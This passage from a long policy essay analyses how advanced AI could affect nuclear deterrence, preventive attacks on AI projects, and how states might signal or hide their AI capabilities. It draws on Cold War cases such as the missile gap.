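An attacker could also target communications. Pimpale notes that air gaps can fail, since the Stuxnet virus reached machines with no internet connection. But he concedes that an attacker cannot easily probe such systems without risking discovery, which would let the defender fix the flaw. Fearon suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. If they use each code only once, no amount of computing can break it, though a spy could still steal the tables.

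The defender has other means of delivery. Drug smugglers move huge volumes of goods across borders, and Fearon asks why a desperate nuclear power could not hide small bombs in a rival's cities in the same way. Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed, long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, seems to be partly a response to American missile defences. Such measures would preserve deterrence, but a world with hidden bombs in its ports would be more dangerous than the present one, and Fearon accepts that the steps states take to restore their deterrents may bring new risks.

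Edward Geist's book on AI and nuclear war argues, in Fearon's summary, that combining the readings of many sensors into a reliable picture of a rival's forces may be beyond any computer, even a quantum one, and that the defender can make the task as hard as it likes by adding decoys. Mathematical limits of this kind often concern the hardest cases, so they might not stop an attacker who needs a good answer on only one particular day. Decoys matter more than these limits because they let the defender create hard cases on purpose. AI could also help to hide weapons as well as find them. In a review of the book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz (2025) singles out Geist's "fog-of-war machines", systems that use AI-made fakes, false signals and radar deception to mislead an enemy.

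### Finding submarines

Pimpale assumes a surprise attack in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison and most of their submarines in port. The attacker then has to find only a handful of submarines at sea. Satellite radar can sometimes detect a moving submarine's surface wake. In clear weather, lasers on satellites could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. Underwater drones would then follow any submarines the satellites found. Pimpale thinks that no single sensor would be enough, but that AI could make a combination of them practical within two to four years.

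Cold War history partly supports his argument. The US Navy placed underwater microphones between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where Soviet submarines had to pass, and sent submarines and aircraft to follow them. A commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s later said that his staff could "do a body count and know exactly where they were". The Soviet deterrent at sea was weaker than most people assumed at the time, but the United States never launched a first strike.

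Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours that he thinks finding every missile submarine will remain out of reach. The oceans cover tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and shipping is making the background noisier while submarines get quieter. Most underwater drones cannot operate for long. Some sensors would have to sit in contested waters, where the defender could sabotage them. The defender could also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cited an assessment by Tom Stefanick that missile submarines will probably stay reliable for at least the next twenty years.

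The two sides disagree mainly about how much detection must improve for an attacker to succeed, and less about how far it could improve. If five submarines are at sea and the attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each, it destroys all five only 59 percent of the time. If the chance for each is 99 percent, it destroys all five 95 percent of the time. Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could ruin the attacker. Pimpale replies that an attacker with good missile defences can tolerate missing a few weapons.

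American submarines spread out across the deep ocean, while Russian and Chinese ones stay in defended waters near home. A China with better AI would have to search most of the world's oceans to disarm the United States. The United States would know roughly where to look for Chinese submarines but would have to search waters that the Chinese navy defends. Pimpale does not think either task is clearly easier.

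### Stopping the missiles that survive

The United States has 44 long-range interceptors, and Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. He imagines thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. The orbital ones would cost $1 trillion at $10 million each, but only $10 billion at $100,000 each, which a superpower could easily afford.

Firing more interceptors might help a good deal, even without better accuracy. Suppose one submarine escapes and fires 200 warheads. If the defence fires ten interceptors at each warhead, and each shot independently has a 55 percent chance of hitting, it has a 93 percent chance of stopping all of them. However, ten shots at $100,000 each cost $1 million, the price of the missile in Pimpale's example, and one missile may carry several warheads. An affordable defence would therefore also need AI to make interceptors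 more accurate. At 90 percent accuracy, four shots per warhead would have a 98 percent chance of stopping the whole salvo.

These figures depend on the assumption that the shots are independent. If all the interceptors share a flaw, or mistake the same decoy for a warhead, ten shots may be no better than one. Only a real attack would show whether they have such a weakness. Fearon adds that hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, that decoys are cheap, and that a country facing a perfect shield could still send its bombs by sea or in a truck.

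On a planned first strike, Fearon's argument is stronger. Pimpale's attacker must be nearly certain of success before it risks its own cities, so the defender can deter it by keeping success in doubt. But neither man has any test data. Pimpale calls his analysis qualitative, since much of the information it would need is secret, and Fearon's estimate of what machines will never do is also a judgement. The same lack of evidence leaves the defender unable to prove that its own weapons would survive, and a government that is losing the AI competition may find that uncertainty hard to tolerate.

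### Attacking before the lead is complete

Pimpale thinks a country in that position could build more weapons, sabotage its rival's AI or seek a treaty. Building more weapons becomes ruinous once the leading country can counter each one for less than it costs. A leading country that expects to win has little reason to sign a treaty. Sabotage works only before the leading country has trained the systems that matter. A lagging country that accepts his forecast therefore has a reason to act soon.

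Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this reasoning as a basis for stability. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they expect a great power to fear for its survival if a rival is about to build superintelligence alone, and to use force to stop it. The threatened power would begin with cyberattacks on data centres and could go on to bomb computing facilities and power plants. Knowing this, no government would try to build superintelligence alone. The three call the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.

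Mutual sabotage resembles nuclear deterrence less than the name suggests. Nuclear deterrence relies on a threat that nobody expects to carry out unless someone attacks, whereas mutual sabotage may require governments to attack first, perhaps repeatedly, to stop projects whose danger they can only guess. Miles Brundage, in the same volume as Fearon's chapter, doubts that outsiders could tell from visible signs alone whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

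In another chapter of the volume, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues that American AI companies have so many sites that crippling them would take far more than a few strikes with low casualties, and that an attack on that scale could start a major war. Cyberattacks and quiet sabotage are safer for the attacker but may achieve less. Threats of equal retaliation may not deter them, because a country that is losing the race might gladly trade damage to its own weak programme for damage to a stronger one. Washington could leave its data centres exposed to attack to reassure Beijing, but it would have to persuade private companies to accept this, and they have so many sites that exposing a few would not be enough. Mazarr's alternative starts from a different view of how dangerous the path to superintelligence is.

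*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against an American race to superintelligence using its supporters' own assumptions. They assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. To be decisive, the advantage would have to come too suddenly for rivals to catch up, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. A well-informed Chinese government would then see the American project as a threat to its survival. It might strike chip plants and data centres before the project was finished, hoping to keep the war limited. The United States could avoid this danger only if China failed to understand the project, never learned of it, or thought it could win the race itself. But the supporters assume that governments do understand what superintelligence would bring, a project that size probably couldn't be kept secret, and the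 United States might lose a close race.

This trap disappears if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, but so does much of the reason to race. If Pimpale is right, the stronger a state's motive to race, the stronger its rivals' motive to attack it.

Katzke and Futerman think there is a way out because they see the contest as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back along with its rival than race. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each country, racing alone 3, both racing 1, and holding back alone 0. Each country then does better to hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. In Root's prisoner's dilemma, each country did better by sabotaging the other whatever it expected the other to do, so trust could not help. Which game applies depends on whether leaders think that even the winner of the race would be in danger, for example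 from a superintelligence it could not control.

### Who would attack, and why

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, asked how likely a preventive war is. The newsletter Import AI lists their four variables:

- what kind of shift in power leaders expect
- how well preventive action would work
- what it would cost
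- how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is

An earlier version of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examined three scenarios in which the pressure to act could lead to war. It rated the probability of war as low in absolute terms, but a preventive war seemed more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. The revised version states this finding in terms of preventive attacks, which also include sabotage and limited strikes.

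There are plausible reasons for the difference. A country that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may be able to use it in the attack. A country trying to stop a rival's project would have to attack over something that does not yet exist and might never work. If the United States lags when AGI arrives, China might therefore attack American laboratories to keep its lead, even without moving against Taiwan. Few of the public warnings mention this danger. An American monopoly would similarly tempt the United States to attack a rival's laboratories.

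Burdette and Demelash found the danger of attack greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military power, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever is first. Import AI points out that experts who convince governments of AI's importance may therefore make an attack more likely. Mueller similarly argues that beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than its real capabilities, so a country in the lead should avoid overselling what AGI could do in war. He acknowledges that Washington has limited control over this message, because companies seeking investment have strong reasons to make large claims and a louder voice than the government.

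Mueller also doubts that Beijing wants to stop the United States from developing AGI. Chinese leaders might prefer to let Americans fund the discoveries and then copy them, believing that China will be better at putting AGI to use. Sabotage would then hurt China by delaying work it hoped to copy, and espionage would be far more valuable. Chinese leaders may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private laboratory. This strategy makes sense if the American lead stays short and secrets keep leaking. It would fail if American laboratories stopped the leaks, if China lacked the chips to run what it copied, or if the first AGI improved itself so quickly that nobody could catch up.

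The evidence on Chinese policy fits Mueller's doubt fairly well. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) describes China's approach as a messy mixture in which AGI is becoming a higher priority but doesn't guide the country's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley. CNAS also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost. The report divides the future into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is about to get it, one has it alone, and both have it. CNAS acknowledges that the phases may blur if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived. A government planning a preventive attack would then have no clear moment to act, though it might also strike too early for fear of missing its chance.

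CNAS calls its method "informed speculation". Two of its recommendations show that Americans think about these options too. It advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first. It also wants officials to rehearse when and how Washington might act to block a Chinese AGI project. Whatever Beijing's own plans are, Chinese planners who read these recommendations have some reason to think Washington is discussing preventive action.

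### Danger without a disarming strike

An AI lead could still matter in a conflict over Taiwan even if every submarine stayed hidden. Fearon accepts that AI could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on the island, and says those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. He proposes protecting conventional missiles the way states protect nuclear ones, by spreading them among submarines, bombers and mobile launchers. He guesses that better targeting will favour defenders once both sides have it, since an invader has to cross open ground or, in this case, water. Cyber weapons could also discourage a complicated attack by making commanders on both sides less sure that their own systems would work. However, a country that could find every enemy intrusion in its own networks while disabling the enemy's networks might briefly have a large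 advantage, though Fearon does not know whether this is realistic.

Fearon thinks a leader is unlikely to plan a disarming strike without a crisis, but that two governments on the edge of war might each worry that the other was about to try one. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite his argument that countermeasures would defeat a first strike, but answer that unjustified fears could still make states quick to attack. A weaker state that is losing ground might hand launch decisions to a machine, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Hackers might also disable one side's weapons without its knowledge, so that both sides enter a war expecting to win. The three risks in their title are being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI. They do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence,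 and they want Washington to avoid provoking it into doing so.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy for governments that do not know which of these forecasts is right. They advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple and to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces as they change, rather than stake everything on winning the AI race or try to slow it down. They took the idea from the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also puts resilience and risk management at the centre of national AI strategy.

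Rideout's spare data centres and better network security threaten nobody, so they should frighten Beijing less than new missiles would. But they are expensive, and Mueller warned in his earlier chapter that a country pays for most defences in advance, while an attacker can choose whatever remains unprotected. Companies that believe they are months from AGI may also refuse to slow down for the sake of resilience. The half of the strategy that aims to counter Chinese forces could alarm Beijing, because a weapon used to defend Taiwan by blinding AI-guided missiles might also blind the sensors that warn China of a nuclear attack.

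## Signalling theory: how a state can prove what its AI can do

Many of the dangers described so far arise because governments may misjudge each other's AI. A state with strong AI could correct its rival's estimate by showing what it has. This was fairly easy with nuclear weapons. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, point out that Soviet leaders paraded missiles through Red Square and let satellites photograph their missile and submarine bases. The Americans could not stop a missile even if they knew all about it, so Moscow gave up little by displaying its weapons.

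Military AI is much harder to show. Analysts can't count it as they counted missiles because, as Sarah Kreps notes in the volume that includes Fearon's chapter, most of the progress lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters. Public test scores also don't measure how good an armed force's data are or how well its commanders use the models.

A warship's appearance can mislead observers about its strength. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's point that Soviet ships looked invincible because they carried their missiles and antennas on deck, while superior American ships looked unimpressive because they kept their missiles inside the hull. Software gives an observer even less to look at, and it changes quickly. A photograph of a missile silo stays accurate for years, but the results of an AI test may apply to a model that its owner replaced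 months ago.

Demonstrating an AI system may also help a rival copy it. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of the American AI company Anthropic put American models six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. He thought the lead would be closer to 18 months if Chinese developers did not "distil" American models, or train their own models on the American models' answers. On this estimate, distillation cuts the American lead by at least half. However, Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, and a single military demonstration would expose a model far less than selling it to the public does.

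### When a display is worth believing

An example with invented numbers shows when a display works. Any state gains 10 if its rival believes it is strong, because the rival then backs off. A strong state that shows its AI loses 4 in secrecy, for a net gain of 6. A weak state would lose 12 by producing a convincing fake, for a net loss of 2. Only strong states put on the display, so a rival that sees it can believe it.

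| Strong state's cost of showing | Weak state's cost of faking | Who puts on the display | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | Strong states only | The state is strong |
| 4 | 6 | Strong states and some weak ones | No proof either way |
| 11 | 12 | Nobody | Nothing, so a real lead deters no one |

If faking costs only 6, a weak state that fools its rival gains a net 4, so a display isn't proof of strength, though it may still be slight evidence. Suppose the rival initially thinks strength and weakness are equally likely, and the reward grows in proportion to its belief that the state is strong. Weak states then fake two times in three, and a display raises that belief from 50 to 60 percent. The reward is then 6, equal to the cost of faking.

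If a strong state had to give up 11 to show its strength and gained only 10 from being believed, it would end up 1 worse off, so it would stay silent. A display therefore proves strength only if the benefit of being believed strong is greater than what a strong state gives up to show its strength and less than what a weak state would give up to fake it.

Many displays of AI are easy to fake. Someone watching a film of a drone swarm cannot tell whether software or hidden operators steered it, and Khrushchev exploited the same kind of doubt with his claims about Soviet missiles. A test would be more convincing if foreign observers chose the weather, the jamming and the targets, but it would also teach them the most about how to defeat the system. Fast progress gives a strong state another reason for secrecy. If a rival expects any lead to disappear within months, the benefit of being believed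 strong might be 3 instead of 10, and the state would keep its secret even if revealing it did only 4 units of harm.

### Which secrets states reveal

A clandestine capability is a military capability that loses value once the rival learns how it works. In *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), Green and Long argue that revealing one can benefit a state in a long peacetime competition, though earlier scholars had mostly seen little reason to do so. A state is most likely to reveal a capability that is not unique, meaning the state has another way to do the same job, and that its rival would struggle to counter.

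The case study in *Conceal or Reveal*, on Cold War efforts to track missile submarines, fits both predictions, though a single case cannot show how often states behave this way. The submarine case also shows how exposure can weaken a capability. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) reports that the Soviets took countermeasures after a spy ring told Moscow how well the US Navy could follow Soviet submarines, and that the Americans needed years to recover part of the tracking ability they had lost.

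That essay gives an example of each choice. According to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING to disrupt the Soviet military's command system. Gartzke and Lindsay write that its alleged methods included computer-simulated voices that would give false orders to aircraft and submarines. AI could now do this far better. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly cheaply, so Washington kept quiet. By contrast, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to prove that Moscow was lying. It had other ways to gather such intelligence, and the Soviet air-defence bureaucracy was likely to resist an expensive overhaul.

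The same two conditions suggest different choices for different uses of military AI:

| Use of AI | Could the owner do the job another way? | Could the rival counter it quickly? | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into enemy networks | Often not | Yes, by fixing the flaw | Conceal |
| Steering large numbers of cheap drones | Yes | Not easily | Reveal |
| Finding ships by combining many sensors | Partly | Partly, with decoys | Show the result and hide the method |

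Holmes recommends the mixed choice more generally. A navy could let a rival see that it can hit ships at a great distance without revealing how its sensors and missiles do it. Green and Long think the United States did something similar with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that stealth worked while feeding them false details about how. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had built a system to counter it. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* adds that a partial disclosure can provoke a rival into spending money on defences against something it only half understands. But with AI, the rival may learn enough from the result alone to start building its own version. Allison, Herzog and colleagues debated this risk with Green and Long in *Correspondence* (2020).

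Concealment has drawbacks in war too. Holmes warns that forces which never practise with a secret weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly. Green and Long describe classified wargames in which the organisers tell players only that certain secret systems exist and will work, which one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust". Secrecy might therefore lead American commanders to underestimate American AI, as it does Chinese commanders. As deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work, later the NSCAI's vice chair, summed up Pentagon policy: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

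### Revealing a secret during a crisis

Green and Long studied long competitions, in which a state can wait years for the right moment. Jensen (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, asks when a state should reveal a secret capability during a crisis. Its formal model has an aggressor and a defender, each unsure of the other's strength, and yields three reasons to reveal:

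- **To substitute for a show of force.** A much stronger state can reveal a weapon to correct a rival that underestimates it, instead of sending ships. The rival must notice the display and understand it.
- **To reduce risk.** When the two sides are about equal and one is gambling, the other can reveal a weapon to show how dangerous the gamble is.
- **To compensate for setbacks elsewhere.** A state whose forces have done badly in another war can reveal something new to stop rivals from marking down its strength.

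Jensen imagines a Chinese air and naval quarantine of Taiwan. If Washington were confident that it was much stronger, it could reveal a secret system and give Chinese leaders time to find a way out. If the two sides were about equal and Beijing were taking a desperate risk, perhaps because of a weak economy or a power struggle, Washington could make the same display with a smaller force than usual to avoid provoking escalation. The logic of compensation applies most clearly to Russia, whose poor performance in Ukraine gives it more reason than the United States to show off new weapons in the coming years. A new Russian AI weapon might therefore be a sign of weakness.

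The advice on gamblers is the least convincing part. Jensen draws on prospect theory, the finding that people take bigger risks when they feel they are losing, but a leader who already feels that way might see a new American weapon as a further loss and gamble more. Timing is a particular problem for AI. Chinese analysts can recognise a new missile within hours of a test, but they might need months to judge whether a new targeting system works, and a crisis may not last that long.

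Jensen also points out that a state can attack its rival's reputation without showing its own capabilities. Social media accounts probably linked to the Chinese Communist Party have used a commercial wargame to simulate Chinese ships helping Houthi forces attack shipping in the Red Sea. If such propaganda convinces people that American defences are weak, Beijing has less need to reveal secrets.

### Strong states that look weak

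In the example with a display worth 10, a rival could treat silence as a sign of weakness whenever a strong state would lose little by showing its strength. Slantchev (2010) argues in *Feigning Weakness* that this inference is unsafe, because a strong state may hide its strength so that its rival goes into a war unprepared.

Slantchev starts with China's entry into the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950 American officials looked for signs that China would fight, such as a large troop movement or air-raid precautions in Beijing, and saw very little. In late November they thought China had at most about 70,000 "volunteers" in Korea. It had secretly sent more than 300,000 soldiers, who marched along mountain roads and had orders to stand motionless whenever an aircraft appeared. Their attack defeated the American-led offensive. Showing the troops might have deterred that offensive, but it would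 also have exposed them to American bombers.

In Slantchev's model, one side makes a demand and the other accepts it or fights. A side that fights can first pay to prepare. To illustrate with invented numbers for Taiwan, suppose China's military AI is either strong or weak, and Washington cannot tell which. A strong China would win 80 percent of the time against unprepared American forces and 50 percent against prepared ones, while a weak China would win 20 and 15 percent. Preparing costs Washington 0.1, where 1 is the value of everything in dispute. Preparation is worth 0.3 to Washington against a strong China but only 0.05 against a weak one, so it is worth the cost only if Washington thinks China is more than 20 percent likely to be strong.

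Suppose Washington initially puts the chance of a strong China at 50 percent, and war reduces each side's payoff by a further 0.05. A strong China can demand 0.65, which reveals its strength and risks a war against prepared forces, worth 0.45 to China. Or it can demand 0.37, as a weak China would, and risk a war against unprepared forces, worth 0.75. In one equilibrium, Washington rejects the large demand 83 percent of the time and the modest one 30 percent of the time, so both are worth about 0.48 to a strong China, which makes the modest demand a quarter of the time. After a modest demand, Washington puts the chance of a strong China at exactly 20 percent and does not prepare.

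One surprising result is that a strong state feigns weakness less often when it would gain more from surprise, because its rival has more to lose and prepares on weaker suspicion. If Washington believes hidden Chinese AI could be devastating in the first hours of a war, it should prepare even if it thinks such AI probably doesn't exist. These preparations would protect against surprise, but Beijing might mistake them for an attack.

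Slantchev also suggests that democracies may be at a disadvantage, since open debate makes it harder for their leaders to hide how willing they are to fight. A state that has fooled its rival can also misread that rival's confidence. If Beijing has fooled Washington and Washington then acts with great confidence, Beijing will dismiss that confidence as a result of the deception, even if Washington has a good reason for it.

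The Korean case is uncertain support for the theory, because Slantchev accepts that war may have been unavoidable by November 1950, in which case China hid its troops simply to fight better. Whether or not the case supports the theory, a lack of impressive Chinese demonstrations is poor evidence that Chinese military AI is weak.

### Cyber weapons that nobody can show

Offensive cyber operations are an extreme case of a capability that disclosure destroys. Stuxnet, the virus that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. A state threatening a cyber attack has to reveal details of its method to be believed, but those details tell the victim what to fix. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem, because the victim cannot credibly promise not to use the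 information to protect itself. They conclude that cyber weapons are better for "winning" than for "warning", and that the reverse is true of nuclear weapons.

Gartzke and Lindsay worry most about the combination of hacking and nuclear weapons. Like Rendall and colleagues, they warn that if a hacker secretly disables a state's nuclear weapons, that state may stand firm in a crisis while its rival expects it to back down. Many analysts fear that a government which discovers such an attack will fire its missiles before it loses them. Gartzke and Lindsay think this could happen, but that the government might instead compromise after learning it is weaker than it had thought. They consider an undetected attack more dangerous.

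Some cyber threats can work. A reputation for skill may discourage attacks in general, and a victim may be unable to remove an implant buried in hardware before the crisis ends. An essay in War on the Rocks proposes "burning" a vulnerability, which means privately telling a rival about one flaw in its systems to suggest that worse ones remain. If AI makes flaws easy to find, a strong state loses less by revealing one, but so does a weaker state that has found only one.

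### Showing restraint

A state may also need to prove what it will not do with its AI. *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts costly signals in AI into four kinds. They differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether its later behaviour changes that cost.

| Kind of signal | How the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
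| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Over time, whatever it does later | Continued verification of AI systems, or accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At once, but it can earn some back | Investment in models whose reasoning people can follow |

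CSET warns that signals can do unintended harm. American statements about "democratic AI", for instance, may offend partner governments that do not share democratic values and expose Washington to charges of hypocrisy. Private companies also send signals, and a foreign government may mistake a company's boast for official policy.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether such signals could avert a preventive attack on the United States if the country seemed about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten another country's survival even when AI would make that easy. They identify two problems.

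The power-shift problem is that a penalty large enough to enforce a promise today may be too small once AI has transformed the balance of power. Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 5 by attacking China now and lose 8 by breaking a public promise not to attack. The promise is believable because the penalty exceeds the gain. If a decisive AI lead raised the gain to 50, a penalty of 8 would no longer deter it. The penalty might also shrink, since a country that dominated the world would care less about other countries' opinions.

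Another problem with sunk and installment costs is that an aggressive United States would be willing to spend as much as a restrained one to look peaceful, so the spending would prove nothing. For example, avoiding a preventive war might be worth 20 to a restrained government but 70 to an aggressive one, which would also get to use its advantage later. Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising. The United States could place valuable assets in escrow and recover them only if it did not attack. But the assets would have to be worth more than the extra 50 that an aggressive government stands to gain in this example, and it is hard to think of any that valuable that Washington would agree to hand over.

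The type-shift problem is that a state's underlying intentions can change, while standard signalling models assume they stay fixed. Elections bring in new leaders, and great power may change the existing ones. If Beijing fully trusted the present president but saw a 10 percent chance of a switch to an aggressive government at each of the next four elections, it would put the chance of restraint lasting through all four at only 66 percent. Continuing diplomacy can help by updating the evidence about American aims, but it cannot show how leaders would behave with more power than anyone has yet held.

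Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make an attack impossible instead of merely discouraging it. An example is AI that reliably refuses to design weapons capable of disarming another country. Developers cannot yet make models refuse this reliably, and China would have to confirm both that the known systems had these limits and that the United States had no secret systems. Even a model that refused to help with an attack might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons.

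These obstacles are severe if Beijing is sure that a decisive advantage is coming, but Patell and Guest stress that Beijing probably won't be sure. It might put the chance that such an advantage is possible at 30 percent, the chance that America would then get it at 50 percent, and the chance that America would use it to destroy China as an independent power at 80 percent. Multiplied together, these put the danger at 12 percent. If Beijing would attack only above 10 percent, a signal of restraint that it only partly believed could be enough, because lowering the last estimate from 80 to 60 percent would reduce the danger to 9 percent.

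### When proof of strength frightens a rival

A display that deters opportunistic aggression can strengthen the motive for preventive attack. In the inequality p × B − C > S, suppose Beijing values winning Taiwan (B) at 100, the cost of war (C) at 60 and waiting (S) at 0. If it puts its chance of success (p) at 0.65, attacking looks better than waiting by 5. Washington then reveals a new AI system, and Beijing lowers its estimate of p to 0.5. If nothing else changed, attacking would now look worse than waiting by 10, and the display would have deterred Beijing.

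But Beijing might also conclude that American AI will keep improving and that its own chances of winning will keep shrinking. Suppose this lowers the value of waiting to −20. Attacking is worth −10, so it is better than waiting by 10. The display has made war more attractive relative to waiting than it was before, even though it reduced China's chance of victory.

The outcome depends on what the display implies about the future. Drones that are already in service and can sink landing craft reduce China's chances today and give little indication of the balance in ten years. Boasts about how fast American models are improving suggest that the balance will shift toward the United States, without reducing China's chances today. A government worried about both dangers should therefore show finished defensive systems and say less about its rate of progress.

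Restraint, as Patell and Guest use the term, applies only to threats to a country's survival, so it is compatible with defending Taiwan. Washington could in principle show that it would defeat a landing while offering evidence that it would leave China's nuclear forces alone. But as with the rideout strategy, some of the AI used to defeat a landing would also be useful for targeting those forces. Software that finds an invasion fleet might also help to find mobile missile launchers.

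### Speed, openness and inspection

Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in the long, unclear period before AGI arrives, when governments assume the worst about what they can't see. She compares it with 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between Washington and Moscow led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster and more visible path to AGI, she argues, would shorten that period. To reduce the guessing, she asks for enough evidence, such as test results, training scale and energy use, to let governments follow each other's progress, but not for full openness. AGI might later help leaders forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or a troop movement, though Kreps accepts that leaders could trust flawed forecasts too much.

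Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same volume that speed is the danger. He says competing companies already cut corners. Outside testing of new models often lasts days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He also notes that the nuclear powers had years to develop hotlines, shared concepts and habits of negotiation, while AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that feared for its nuclear deterrent might then strike on incomplete information because it had no time to get more.

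Shortening the dangerous period helps only if it does not make each year much more dangerous. With a 1 percent chance of war each year, a 20-year wait carries a total risk of about 18 percent. If a race cut the wait to five years but raised the yearly chance to 5 percent, the total would be about 23 percent. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then looks closer to Brundage's forecast, so AI may advance as fast as Kreps wanted even if governments do not arrange the openness that was supposed to make that speed safe. She concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret could end up at a disadvantage.

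Both would like governments to see more of each other's AI. Brundage suggests starting with computing power, because advanced chips come from few suppliers and large data centres are hard to hide. But counting chips would not show who controls them or what they are running, so governments would also need to audit the systems themselves.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, think governments would refuse such audits. They place AI in what they call a "dead zone", where civilian and military uses look almost identical and the technology is used throughout both the economy and the armed forces. To check whether a logistics model also plans military operations, inspectors would need to see its code, its training data and how its owner uses it. That access could also expose the owner's military weaknesses and commercial secrets. Nuclear inspections carry less of this risk,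 because inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft by visiting a power station. A state that invited inspectors in to prove its AI's strength would face the same problem, since they would also discover its weaknesses.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" and agree to make military AI look different from civilian AI, perhaps by running it on separate hardware or giving it a digital watermark. They cite long-range missiles and space rockets as a precedent. The superpowers deployed the two in similar ways in the 1960s, but by the 1970s military planners had put missiles in hardened underground silos while civilian agencies kept their rockets above ground, so observers could easily tell them apart. Military planners and civilian agencies each had practical reasons for those choices. With AI, armed forces have a practical reason to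 do the opposite and use the best commercial models. The absence of a watermark also would not prove that a system was civilian.

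## Cold War cases of a feared or feigned technological gap

For most of the Cold War, Washington and Moscow judged each other's weapons without inspectors. At least three times, one of them came to believe that it was behind, or soon would be, in a technology that might decide a nuclear war. The United States feared a lag in the late 1950s and again in the late 1970s, so those cases are a rough test of whether a perceived American lag invites aggression. Soviet leaders feared falling behind in the early 1980s, and that case is a test of the opposite danger, that the side that fears a lag will launch a preventive attack.

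### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. That autumn it launched Sputnik I and II, the first artificial satellites. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA in-house history, date the controversy from an estimate that December in which American intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet ICBM programme had "an extremely high priority" and might be a crash effort. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, the future president warned that an approaching "missile-lag period" would be most dangerous from 1960 to 1964, though he accepted that the United States would still have enough weapons to devastate the Soviet Union.

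Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear. In February 1959 he declared that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs, and that June CIA analysts accepted this as fact. The American defense secretary told Congress that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In February 1960 the intelligence agencies approved a forecast, though the Air Force thought its later figures were too low. Parkinson and Potter compare the forecast with the number of launchers that analysts eventually concluded the Soviet Union had.

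| Date | Soviet launchers in service | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
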